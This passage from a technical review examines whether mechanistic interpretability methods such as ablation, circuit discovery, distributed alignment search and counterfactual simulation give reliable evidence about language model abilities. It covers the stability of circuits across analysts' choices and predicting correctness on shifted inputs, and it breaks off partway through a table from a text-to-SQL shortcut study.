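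But 0.5 is a very low threshold on this measure. Suppose the ten abilities have scores of 0, 1, 2, ..., 9 in one model and the same scores in reverse order in another. Scaled to add up to 1, the two profiles have a similarity of 0.64 (using base-2 logarithms), although the most important ability in one model is the least important in the other. An average of 0.64 is therefore no evidence that the models' profiles agree. A rank correlation would be more informative.

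### Two missing comparisons

As with circuits, a fall in score is hard to attribute to one ability without comparing it to the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) includes this random control and also spreads the selected parameters evenly across layers, so that damage to one critical layer can't explain the result. Kim and colleagues report no random control.

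They also don't report how the damaged models did on the diagnostic questions. This omission is more serious, because those results would show whether the ablation had removed the intended ability. Grade-school word problems require arithmetic. If removing "quantitative reasoning" lowers the score on such problems by three points, the most likely explanation is that the model can still do most of its arithmetic, perhaps because other parameters do the same job. A low AIS would be evidence about the benchmark only if the same ablation had greatly reduced performance on the quantitative questions and reduced it much less on the other nine sets.

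The full table allows a partial check, since each ablation can serve as a control for the others. On GSM8K, the score for quantitative reasoning is 0.060, the same as for spatial reasoning and slightly below the 0.069 average for the other nine abilities. So the parameters for quantitative reasoning matter no more to this mathematics benchmark than those for other abilities, on average.

One possible reason is that importance scores tend to pick out parameters that the model needs for everything. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, used the same formula on LLaMA-2, adding up the scores over training in six languages. They then removed the top 3% and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For Arabic, it rose from 6.8 to more than 127,000. Removing a random 3% raised it only to 7.9, so the formula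 clearly finds important parameters. But the top 3% destroyed the model's performance in all 30 languages tested, including those that hadn't contributed to the scores. (Zhang and colleagues were looking for a shared core, and also found smaller sets of parameters that mattered mainly to one language or to closely related ones.)

Removing a tiny fraction of a model's parameters can make its performance collapse. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) similarly scores each parameter by multiplying it by its gradient. Removing about 1,500 of Llama 3.2 3B's roughly 3 billion parameters, chosen for their extreme scores, brought performance close to zero on most of the paper's tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. After a larger ablation, Qwen3 4B answered a word problem about a boy named Greg by repeating his name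 over and over. The parameter with the highest score on mathematics questions may therefore be one that the model needs to write any coherent answer.

Kim and colleagues removed a far larger share of parameters and did far less harm. This may be because they removed only MLP parameters; including attention parameters lowered GSM8K accuracy to about 10%. They probably avoided the most fragile parameters this way, but the procedure doesn't exclude MLP parameters that all ten abilities share. All ten sets of diagnostic questions are in English and offer four options, so parameters that help the model read a question and pick an option could score highly on every set.

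### Removing the shared parameters first

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, made both of the missing comparisons for one ability. They scored parameters by a slightly different formula, the size of the parameter times the strength of the activations it receives. They counted a parameter as specific to mathematics if it was among the top-scoring parameters for mathematics but not for another kind of task, either reading comprehension or general knowledge. For example, if parameters A, B, C and D scored highest for mathematics, and B, C, E and F for reading, only A and D would count as specific to mathematics.

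In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, removing every parameter on the mathematics list destroyed performance on GSM8K, reading and general knowledge. Removing only the filtered parameters still destroyed performance on GSM8K, but reduced performance on the other tasks about as much as removing random parameters did. Multiplying the filtered parameters by 1.1 (1.01 in the largest model) raised GSM8K scores by 4–17%.

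This is much better evidence for an isolated ability than the AIS for quantitative reasoning, but it has two weaknesses. First, Christ and colleagues tried several amounts of removal and reported the one that worked best. Second, GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, whereas the two comparison tasks are multiple choice, so some of the filtered parameters may support extended writing and have little to do with mathematics. A written task without any numbers would test this.

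A random control is not enough to establish specificity. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, looked for attention heads behind eight functions, including retrieval (finding information in the context) and recall (remembering facts from training). They suppressed the heads for one function, or an equal number of random heads, and counted how many answers stayed close to the model's original ones:

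| Heads suppressed | Llama 3.1 8B: retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B: recall | Qwen3 8B: retrieval | Qwen3 8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In both models, suppressing either set of heads harms that set's own function more than suppressing random heads does. In Qwen, the harm is mainly to that function. But in Llama, suppressing the retrieval heads disrupts recall even more than suppressing the recall heads does. An evaluator who used only random heads as a control might have concluded that Llama's retrieval heads were specific to retrieval. Kim and colleagues mainly studied Llama, and methods of this kind may not be able to separate contextual recall from long-term knowledge in that model.

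### Abilities from human psychology

Kim and colleagues chose their ten abilities before examining any parameters, so their units, like most circuits, are bounded by human-defined categories. The procedure would find a top 1.024% of parameters for any set of questions, even questions about animals, and removing them would probably lower some benchmark scores a little. If the ten sets of parameters overlap, the procedure is therefore almost certain to show that benchmarks combine several abilities.

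Kim and colleagues expect some overlap, because human abilities are correlated too, and consider it useful for showing which skills a benchmark combines. They aim for each set of diagnostic questions to be linked most strongly, though not exclusively, to its own ability. This is a reasonable standard, and a table showing how each ablation affected each set of questions would test whether it was met. They mention "distinct weight clusters" but give no figures for how much the sets of parameters overlap.

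Categories from human psychology can still turn out to fit a model. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, took four broad domains from brain research and tested them in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They made pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, for 46 tasks. Using attribution patching, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to each task. They then patched in those neurons' activations from the other problem in the pair and measured the effect on every other task:

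| Domain of the ablated neurons | Average fall in accuracy, other tasks in the same domain | Average fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how many important neurons they shared, without using the domain labels, and the groups largely matched the four domains. Tasks in one domain often share vocabulary, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, the method separated only language from everything else. The pattern of damage was also similar across the six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.59.

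This is the best evidence so far that some broad, human-derived categories correspond to something inside models. The averages may make the domains look somewhat more coherent than they are, because some tasks within a domain are close variants, such as the same subtraction written in digits and in words. The result gives little support to a finer list of ten abilities. Kim and colleagues treat deductive, inductive and quantitative reasoning as three separate abilities, but the corresponding tasks here belong to one domain, formal reasoning, and tend to share neurons. If Llama 3.1 8B is organised similarly, it isn't surprising that removing "deductive" parameters lowers its GSM8K score about as much as removing "quantitative" ones.

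*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) reached a less favourable result with larger units. It linked skills to whole modules in three Llama-family models and looked for groups of skills that relied on similar modules. The groups didn't match standard cognitive categories such as memory and language. Training only the modules linked to a skill also gave no clear advantage over training an equal number of random modules, but this is weaker evidence, since the best place to add a skill may not be where the model already stores it. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a single module can contain neurons from several domains.

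Kim and colleagues could test their list of abilities by running the same procedure on ten arbitrary sets of questions, such as sets sorted by topic, each mixing all the abilities. If these sets produced equally varied benchmark profiles, the names of the abilities would explain very little. The test would also take fairly little compute. Scoring the parameters for one ability took about 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and setting them to zero took another five minutes on one. Ablating random parameters would need only the second step.

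## Whether different analyses of the same model find the same units

Kim and colleagues tried several amounts of damage before settling on one, and another team could reasonably have chosen another. Most mechanistic results depend on such choices. If these choices lead two competent analysts to identify different units in the same model, neither unit alone is enough to support a claim about what the model can do.

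### The analyst's choices

An analyst who looks for a circuit has to settle at least seven things:

- *Attribution method*: how to estimate each part's effect on the output.
- *Corruption*: how to alter the input, for example by swapping two names or using a random one.
- *Ablation*: whether to replace an activation with zero, an average or its value on the corrupted input.
- *Metric*: how to measure the change in the output.
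- *Threshold*: how large an effect a part needs, or how much of the behaviour the circuit must account for.
- *Granularity*: whether the parts are edges, components, neurons or features.
- *Random seed*: which examples the program happens to draw.

The units an analysis finds depend partly on how it is done. EAP-IG and RelP often select different parts of a model, and SAEs of different sizes learn different features. Granularity can also affect whether two tasks seem to share a mechanism. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. With EAP-IG, the component circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma 2 models overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00. Neuron circuits never overlapped by more than 0.19 in any model, except for the two halves of ARC.

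### A sweep of 15,840 analyses

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's "general logic". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two analysts using circuits for this purpose would file the same statement. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, varying the wording of the prompts and all the choices above except the circuit's granularity. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale preregistered the plan. One attribution method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 52% of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a result.

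A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour occurs (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). A conclusion flips when two analyses lead to different statements. The flip rate is the share of all pairs for which this happens:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that led to statement c. If two of four analyses point to early layers, one to middle layers and one to late layers, F is 1 − 2/12 = 0.83, because five of the six pairs of analyses led to different statements.

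The overall flip rate was 0.7316. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", which contradicts it, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a claim only if at least 80% of defensible analyses support it, which is the loosest of the study's three standards.

Agreeing on any one choice would help only a little:

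| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Ablation | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Attribution method | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Threshold | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Corruption | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
| Prompt wording | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
| Random seed | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000, nearly a third of all the edges in the model. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 0.27, which means more than a quarter of the pairs still placed the behaviour in different parts of the network. Random circuits had a rate of 0.38 in the same comparison, so the methods do find some structure.

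The sweep probably overstates how much publishable circuits disagree. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and random guessing between the two names would give 50%. A careful analyst would reject the worst of these circuits as unfaithful, although they pass published selection rules. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

### An overlap that came from tie-breaking

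How analysts compare circuits can matter as much as how they find them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had kept 75% of the weights at zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in its circuits. The lists had an average overlap of 0.67 on problems both models solved, which suggests the models work in much the same way.

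However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by position in the model. If the same twenty heads tie for ten places in two models, a program that takes them in order will pick the same ten both times. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores were unchanged. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. Even repeated extractions from a single model overlapped only slightly more than random selections of the same size (0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.77).

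Other conclusions held up better. Sheng and Fu prepared models for reinforcement learning in three ways, and the three ranked in the same order by circuit size in repeated extractions. They also removed the parts that a sparse model used for combined proofs but not for the individual steps. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual steps stayed above 99%. A claim about the effect of removing parts can therefore be sound even when a claim to have found the definitive list of heads for a task is not.

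### Statistical noise

The simplest explanation for the disagreements is that analysts use too few examples. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched each edge of GPT-2 small separately to measure its exact effect on each input. An edge's effect typically varied from input to input by about half its average size. When they used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average.

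They then used EAP-IG to find circuits for three tasks in three models, running it for each task and model on 100 datasets drawn at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed. Two circuits for the same task and model overlapped by 0.56 on average. Changing the settings could reduce the overlap more than resampling the data did. In one Llama model, two circuits found with different settings for the task of choosing a later year had an overlap of 0.09, although both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. The IOI results for that model are less informative, since every setting produced a circuit of at most 12 edges that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

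If noise is the cause, circuits should converge as analysts add examples or combine several runs. Doing so would help with the unstable circuits in that study, but probably not much with Mahale's sweep. The random seed in that sweep determined which prompts the program sampled, and holding the seed fixed barely changed the flip rate.

### Methods that answer different questions

Two analyses can also disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. When either of two heads is enough for a behaviour, an analyst who tests for sufficiency will include both heads, and one who tests for necessity may include neither.

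One of Mahale's metrics measures sufficiency, and another, called comprehensiveness, measures necessity. This difference may be why the choice of metric matters more than any other choice. How researchers corrupt the input can also change what they measure. When Méloux and Peyrard's team added more random noise to the input, different edges seemed important, perhaps because the model handles small and large disturbances differently.

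If this explanation is right, analysts who ask exactly the same question should get the same answer. When only the metric was matched, 59% of Mahale's pairs still conflicted, but two analyses with the same metric and different ablations may still address different questions. A better test would fix the metric, corruption and ablation, and vary only the search method.

### Several good descriptions of one network

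Even unlimited data and a single precise question may not identify a unique circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to compute it:

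- "A or B", but not "A and B"
- "A without B", or "B without A"

The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They tried every circuit and judged all of them by the same standard, so neither sampling noise nor differing criteria can explain this. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. It is therefore hard to predict how many explanations a language model would have, since it is much larger but also performs far more tasks.

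Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits, with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits they had already found. They found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both got every answer right. The two shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. In a set of 20 circuits, only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, that number rose only to 20 edges, so the penalty wasn't responsible for most of the variety.

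Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no single, indispensable mechanism for the task. The evidence against a unique circuit is strong, but the overlap figure makes the circuits seem more independent than they are. A core of only 11 shared edges achieved over 90% accuracy alone. Removing either of the two large circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, although most of the other circuit was still in place. If the two were independent mechanisms, each should have been able to compensate for the loss of the other. The few shared edges probably account for much of the accuracy, and the searches differ in which other edges they add. Chen and colleagues did find working circuits without the three most important edges, but only after separating the sentences by the order of the names.

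### Telling different circuits from different mechanisms

Running two circuits on each other's inputs can help show whether a structural difference between them matters. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. They varied how common the words were and ran the circuit search three times for each condition. In the largest of five models, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs of a condition. Yet circuits did about as well on another run's test data as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges that recurred in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

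To check that the test behind this result could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model in six models. In those six, circuits scored 99.9% on their own rule and only 58% on the other.

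Mahale replies that the circuits in the sweep are not interchangeable in this way, because they are right on different examples. Their agreement beyond what their accuracy alone would produce was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. But circuits that are close to guessing would disagree at random anyway, and the most accurate ones make too few errors for a useful comparison. The test would be more convincing if it were repeated on circuits that pass a strict accuracy standard, with one circuit's inputs given to another.

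None of this shows whether a model contains several mechanisms for one task. An analyst could test that by removing two candidate circuits separately and then together. If the behaviour survives the removal of either circuit but not both, the model probably has two mechanisms that can each produce it. If removing either one alone destroys the behaviour, the circuits probably share an essential part, or each performs part of the task.

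### Benchmark scores move too

Benchmark results also depend on the method of measurement, so it would be unfair to hold circuits to a stricter standard. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups, which differed in the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. Most set-ups scored the answer the model wrote, but two scored the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability. One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. On average, 85% of a model's correct answers in the standard set-up became wrong in at least one other set-up.

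This 85% isn't comparable with Mahale's 73%, because one bad set-up out of 26 makes an answer count as unstable, whereas the flip rate compares two analyses at a time. The ranking was steadier than the scores. Four models came first in at least one set-up, but two of them won 24 of the 26, usually by a wide margin.

Agents add another source of variation, the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to nearly 48 percentage points. In a much smaller test, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed between 6 and 10 of the same 15 customer-service tasks, depending on the scaffold.

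Benchmarks have an advantage here because the agency with its eligibility rules can test a model with the prompts and scaffold that its staff will use, which gives it a good reason to prefer that set-up. Nobody will use the model with some of its heads ablated, so the agency's purpose can't determine whether zero or average ablation is better. It can sometimes determine which corruption to use, for example if the agency cares only about how the model applies income limits.

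### What a report would have to disclose

Taken together, these studies suggest that anyone reporting a mechanistic unit should state:

- The model version, the behaviour, the examples and the corrupted inputs.
- The attribution method, ablation, metric, threshold and granularity, including the rule for breaking ties.
- The other options that a competent analyst could have defended, the share of them that lead to the same conclusion, and how many analyses produced no circuit.
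- The overlap between circuits from resampled data, next to the overlap between random selections of the same size.
- The circuit's accuracy on new examples when only its own edges are active. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a looser test, which also keeps the other outgoing edges of the same components, can add 22 to 85 percentage points.
- The rule that turns a circuit into a conclusion, fixed before the analysis.

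Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. That standard would be too lenient in a case like Sheng and Fu's, where random selections already overlap by 0.75.

Full disclosure would also take a lot of computation. Extracting 75 circuits from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters took Bayat Makou's team about 736 GPU-hours. An evaluator with less computing power could make a narrower claim, for example that removing certain parts hurts performance on one task more than on others. They could test this under several ablations and corruptions without showing that no other circuit would suffice.

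## Whether knowing the mechanism predicts success on new inputs

The strongest argument for finding mechanistic units is that they could help an evaluator predict when a model will fail. An evaluator can't test every input a model will receive. But an evaluator who knows how the model gets its right answers could decide whether to trust its answer on a new input by checking whether the same mechanism is at work. The mechanism doesn't have to be the only correct description of the model for this to work.

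*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this argument directly. Out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from the inputs used to fit a method.

### A causal model of a price check

One of their tasks, PriceTag, asks questions such as "Does the following item cost between $2 and $8? Item: $5." An obvious way to answer is to make two checks:

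- P: is the price above the lower bound?
- Q: is the price below the upper bound?

The answer is "yes" if both are true. This is a *high-level causal model*, a short algorithm with named variables that a researcher proposes as a simplified account of what the network does.

Several algorithms may fit the same behaviour. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) designed the task and, in *Interpretability at Scale*, proposed four algorithms that Alpaca, an early model with 7 billion parameters, might use to solve it. All four always give the right answer. Two use boundary checks and differ only in whether the second check is a separate variable. A third compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range, and a fourth treats the range as a single variable.

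An *interchange intervention* can help to separate them. It is activation patching guided by a causal model. Take these two inputs:

| Input | Range | Price | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $2 to $8 | $9 | true | false | no |
| Source | $3 to $7 | $5 | true | true | yes |

Copying Q from the source into the base makes both checks true, so the causal model answers "yes" even though $9 is outside the range. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, but replaces the activations at the place that supposedly holds Q with those from the source. If the network also switches to "yes", this supports the causal model. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the causal model's answer.

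When tested on Alpaca, the two boundary-check causal models reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at least as high as Alpaca's 85% accuracy on the task. The other two causal models peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for random directions. A causal model can therefore fail its test, whereas the category from which a circuit search usually starts cannot.

### Finding a variable among the neurons

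The researcher still needs to know which activations to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show why single neurons may be the wrong place to look. The network computes "A and B", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94A − 0.34B

h₂ = 0.34A + 0.94B

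It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, and is always right. The neurons are at −0.34 and 0.94 when only B is true, and at 0.60 and 1.28 when both inputs are true.

The network stores A in a direction that involves both neurons. If a researcher assumes that h₁ alone stores A, and copies h₁'s value of 0.60 from the second run into the first, the swap fails. A should now be true, and B already was, so the network should answer "true", but the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and it answers "false". If the researcher rotates the pair of values by 20 degrees before each swap, and back again afterwards, every swap works.

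*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such directions. For each pair of inputs, it makes this swap:

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

- h_base and h_source are the activations at one place in the network on the two inputs.
- R holds a few perpendicular directions, and RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them.

The network continues its computation from h_new. Training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answers match the causal model's as often as possible. For PriceTag, Huang's team found both variables at the whole-dollar part of the item's price, with P in layers 8–10 and Q in layers 11–12 of Llama 3 8B.

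Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches for it. The resulting unit has a clear meaning only if someone has already guessed the algorithm.

### From a variable to a prediction

Huang and colleagues propose two ways to judge whether a model's answer is right, for example when it answers "yes" to a PriceTag question that has a lira sign in place of the dollar sign. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

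*Counterfactual simulation* copies the variable from the new input into examples that the model has already answered correctly. If the "yes" came from the two checks, Q should be true in the new input. Copying Q into an example that failed only the upper bound should then turn its "no" into a "yes". The score is the share of examples in which the swap has the implied effect:

score = (number of swaps that give the implied answer) / k

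Here k is the number of examples. If the swap works in nine out of ten, the score is 0.9. If it works in only five, the model probably reached its "yes" in some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. Using several examples averages out the effects of their wording and numbers, but every prediction takes k extra runs of the model. A "no" is harder to check because failing either test is enough to produce one. The model also seemed to skip the second test when the first one failed.

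*Value probing* avoids the extra runs. It trains a probe, a simple classifier, to classify the variable as true or false from the directions that DAS found. The probe's confidence on a new input is used to predict whether the answer is right. Confidence of 98% suggests that it is, and 55% suggests that something has gone wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common ones. *Confidence* is the probability the model assigns to its own output. A *correctness probe* is trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations, often those at the last token of the prompt.

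### Results when the inputs change

The study evaluates predictions by AUC-ROC, the same measure as the AUROC used for predictions from demand ratings. Suppose a method gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

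Huang and colleagues used five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- PriceTag.
- Indirect object identification (IOI).
- RAVEL, which asks what country a city is in.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP, which tells the model to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter and then asks which book a passage is from.

They fitted the methods on ordinary prompts, then changed the prompts for each task in two ways that left the task itself the same. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. Typos in PriceTag, for instance, lowered its accuracy from 96% to 80%. These are the AUROCs for one change per task, with the best version of each method:

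| Change | Confidence | Correctness probe, last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI: names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU: extra, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation scored best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Tests on ordinary prompts would not have revealed this advantage. On ordinary PriceTag questions, the correctness probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.955 versus 0.907), but its score fell by a third with a new currency sign.

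The likely reason is that a correctness probe can use anything that correlates with right answers in its training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes still work well if researchers train a new one for each kind of data. The activations therefore still contain information about correctness after the data changes, but a probe trained on other data doesn't extract it properly. A causal variable should be more reliable because the model uses it to produce the answer. Huang's results support this explanation, since the same method gave very different scores depending on which activations it used. On IOI sentences with Chinese names, a correctness probe scored 0.806 on the causal variable, 0.607 on the last token, and 0.541 on activations outside the causal variable.

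Another experiment on RAVEL varied the size of the change. Each prompt began with two example cities from one country. When the country was Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72%, and the best version of confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. Counterfactual simulation was therefore more useful than confidence when the model was less accurate.

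### Where the advantage disappears

On ordinary MMLU questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. None of the other methods based on causal variables beat confidence either. The causal model for MMLU covers only how the language model picks an option's position and outputs its letter, not subject matter such as law or algebra. A language model that has learned a false legal rule can therefore carry out this step perfectly and still answer incorrectly.

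Counterfactual simulation did perform best when the researchers added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". This may be because the extra option interferes with choosing a position, the one step that the causal model describes. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge of a mechanism is enough to improve predictions. That seems true when a change to the input affects the known part of the mechanism, but it gives little reason to expect good predictions about gaps in a model's knowledge.

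The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the methods look more useful than they might be in practice. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In a balanced set, 80% of its flags are real errors. But if the model is right 91% of the time, as in PriceTag with the new currency sign, 1,000 answers include 90 wrong ones and 910 right ones. The method flags 72 of the wrong answers and 182 of the right ones, so only 28% of its flags are real errors. This could still save work, since someone could find 72 of the 90 errors by checking 254 answers instead of all 1,000.

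Counterfactual simulation predicts whether a single answer is right, not whether the model has a capability. An evaluator could average its scores over many inputs, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC doesn't make that average a good estimate of the failure rate. The assessor built on ADeLe's demand ratings gives calibrated probabilities, but Huang and colleagues did not compare their methods with such a predictor. They also ran counterfactual simulation only on models with up to 13 billion parameters, because running it on the 70-billion-parameter model would have taken too much computation.

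The agency with its eligibility rules could easily write a causal model of an income-limit check, which is almost the same as PriceTag. But a line of ordinary software could make the same comparison without errors. The agency would gain more from a causal model of a step that ordinary software can't do, such as deciding which payments count as income, though that model would be much harder to write.

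### The same methods on code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applies Huang's methods to a harder task. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with a single "yes" or "no" whether each program was correct. The researchers used DAS to find the directions that control this verdict, then predicted whether the verdict was right.

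When they trained the predictors on one programming language and tested them on another, Qwen's results resembled Huang's. The ordinary correctness probe fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while both causal methods fell only from 0.76 to 0.73. Averaged over the pairs of languages, value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. Scores fell further when the benchmark changed. After training on programming contests, all of Qwen's trained predictors scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, on more practical tasks.

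For Qwen, value probing worked as well as counterfactual simulation, so the extra runs added nothing once DAS had found the directions. Random sets of six directions did much worse than the six that DAS had learned, so the advantage didn't come just from using few directions. However, when the researchers compared only programs for the same problem, the causal methods were no better than the ordinary probe, at about 0.62. Their advantage therefore came mainly from identifying problems on which Qwen judges badly, which is closer to estimating a problem's difficulty than to detecting a fault in one answer.

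A high IIA did not guarantee good predictions. In some layers of gpt-oss, swaps changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but value probing scored only 0.52 to 0.58. The directions controlled the verdict but were little use for predicting whether it was right. Huang and colleagues had seen something similar in early layers, and suggested that a model may compute some variables easily whether or not its final answer is correct. Evaluators therefore have to test a causal variable's predictions separately, on data that was not used to find the variable.

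### Predicting without a cause

A feature can also predict behaviour without producing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. Only the first rule accepts "())(", which has two of each but closes a bracket that was never opened.

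All the models did almost perfectly on strings like those in training, but they followed different rules on strings such as "())(". Some had attention heads that tracked where the nesting broke down, even though every badly nested training string also had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so attention on familiar inputs predicted behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

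The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of nesting head became worse at applying the nesting rule, but models with another type became better at it. The presence of this second type had predicted that a model would apply the rule, even though the heads themselves worked against it. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings correlated at only 0.24. This is a concern for Huang's methods too, because DAS learns its directions from ordinary inputs, and those directions may play a different role on unusual ones.

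*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar split in language models. Intervening on directions specific to one kind of truth mostly made a model more truthful, but intervening on the direction shared by all kinds made it less truthful. The paper suggests the shared direction may still be good enough for monitoring.

Huang claims only that causal features predict more reliably than others, so these results don't contradict Huang's. Li and colleagues could also observe how hundreds of models behaved on the new strings, which let them learn which patterns went with which rule. Someone evaluating one large model doesn't have hundreds of models to compare, so a causal test may be the best available reason to expect a feature to keep predicting.

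### A high score without reading the schema

Mechanistic evidence might also show that a good score depends on a shortcut. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with database requests. The model has to turn each request into SQL, a database query language, using the schema, which lists the table and column names. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema has a "backup" table with a "website" column, so the correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`.

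They fine-tuned two copies of a model with 33 million parameters. One saw the schema with every training example, and the other never saw it. They then tested both copies with and without the schema:

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Correct names | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.5% | 72.1% |
| No | Yes | 83.6% | 10.4% |
| Yes | No | 40.4% | 0.0% |
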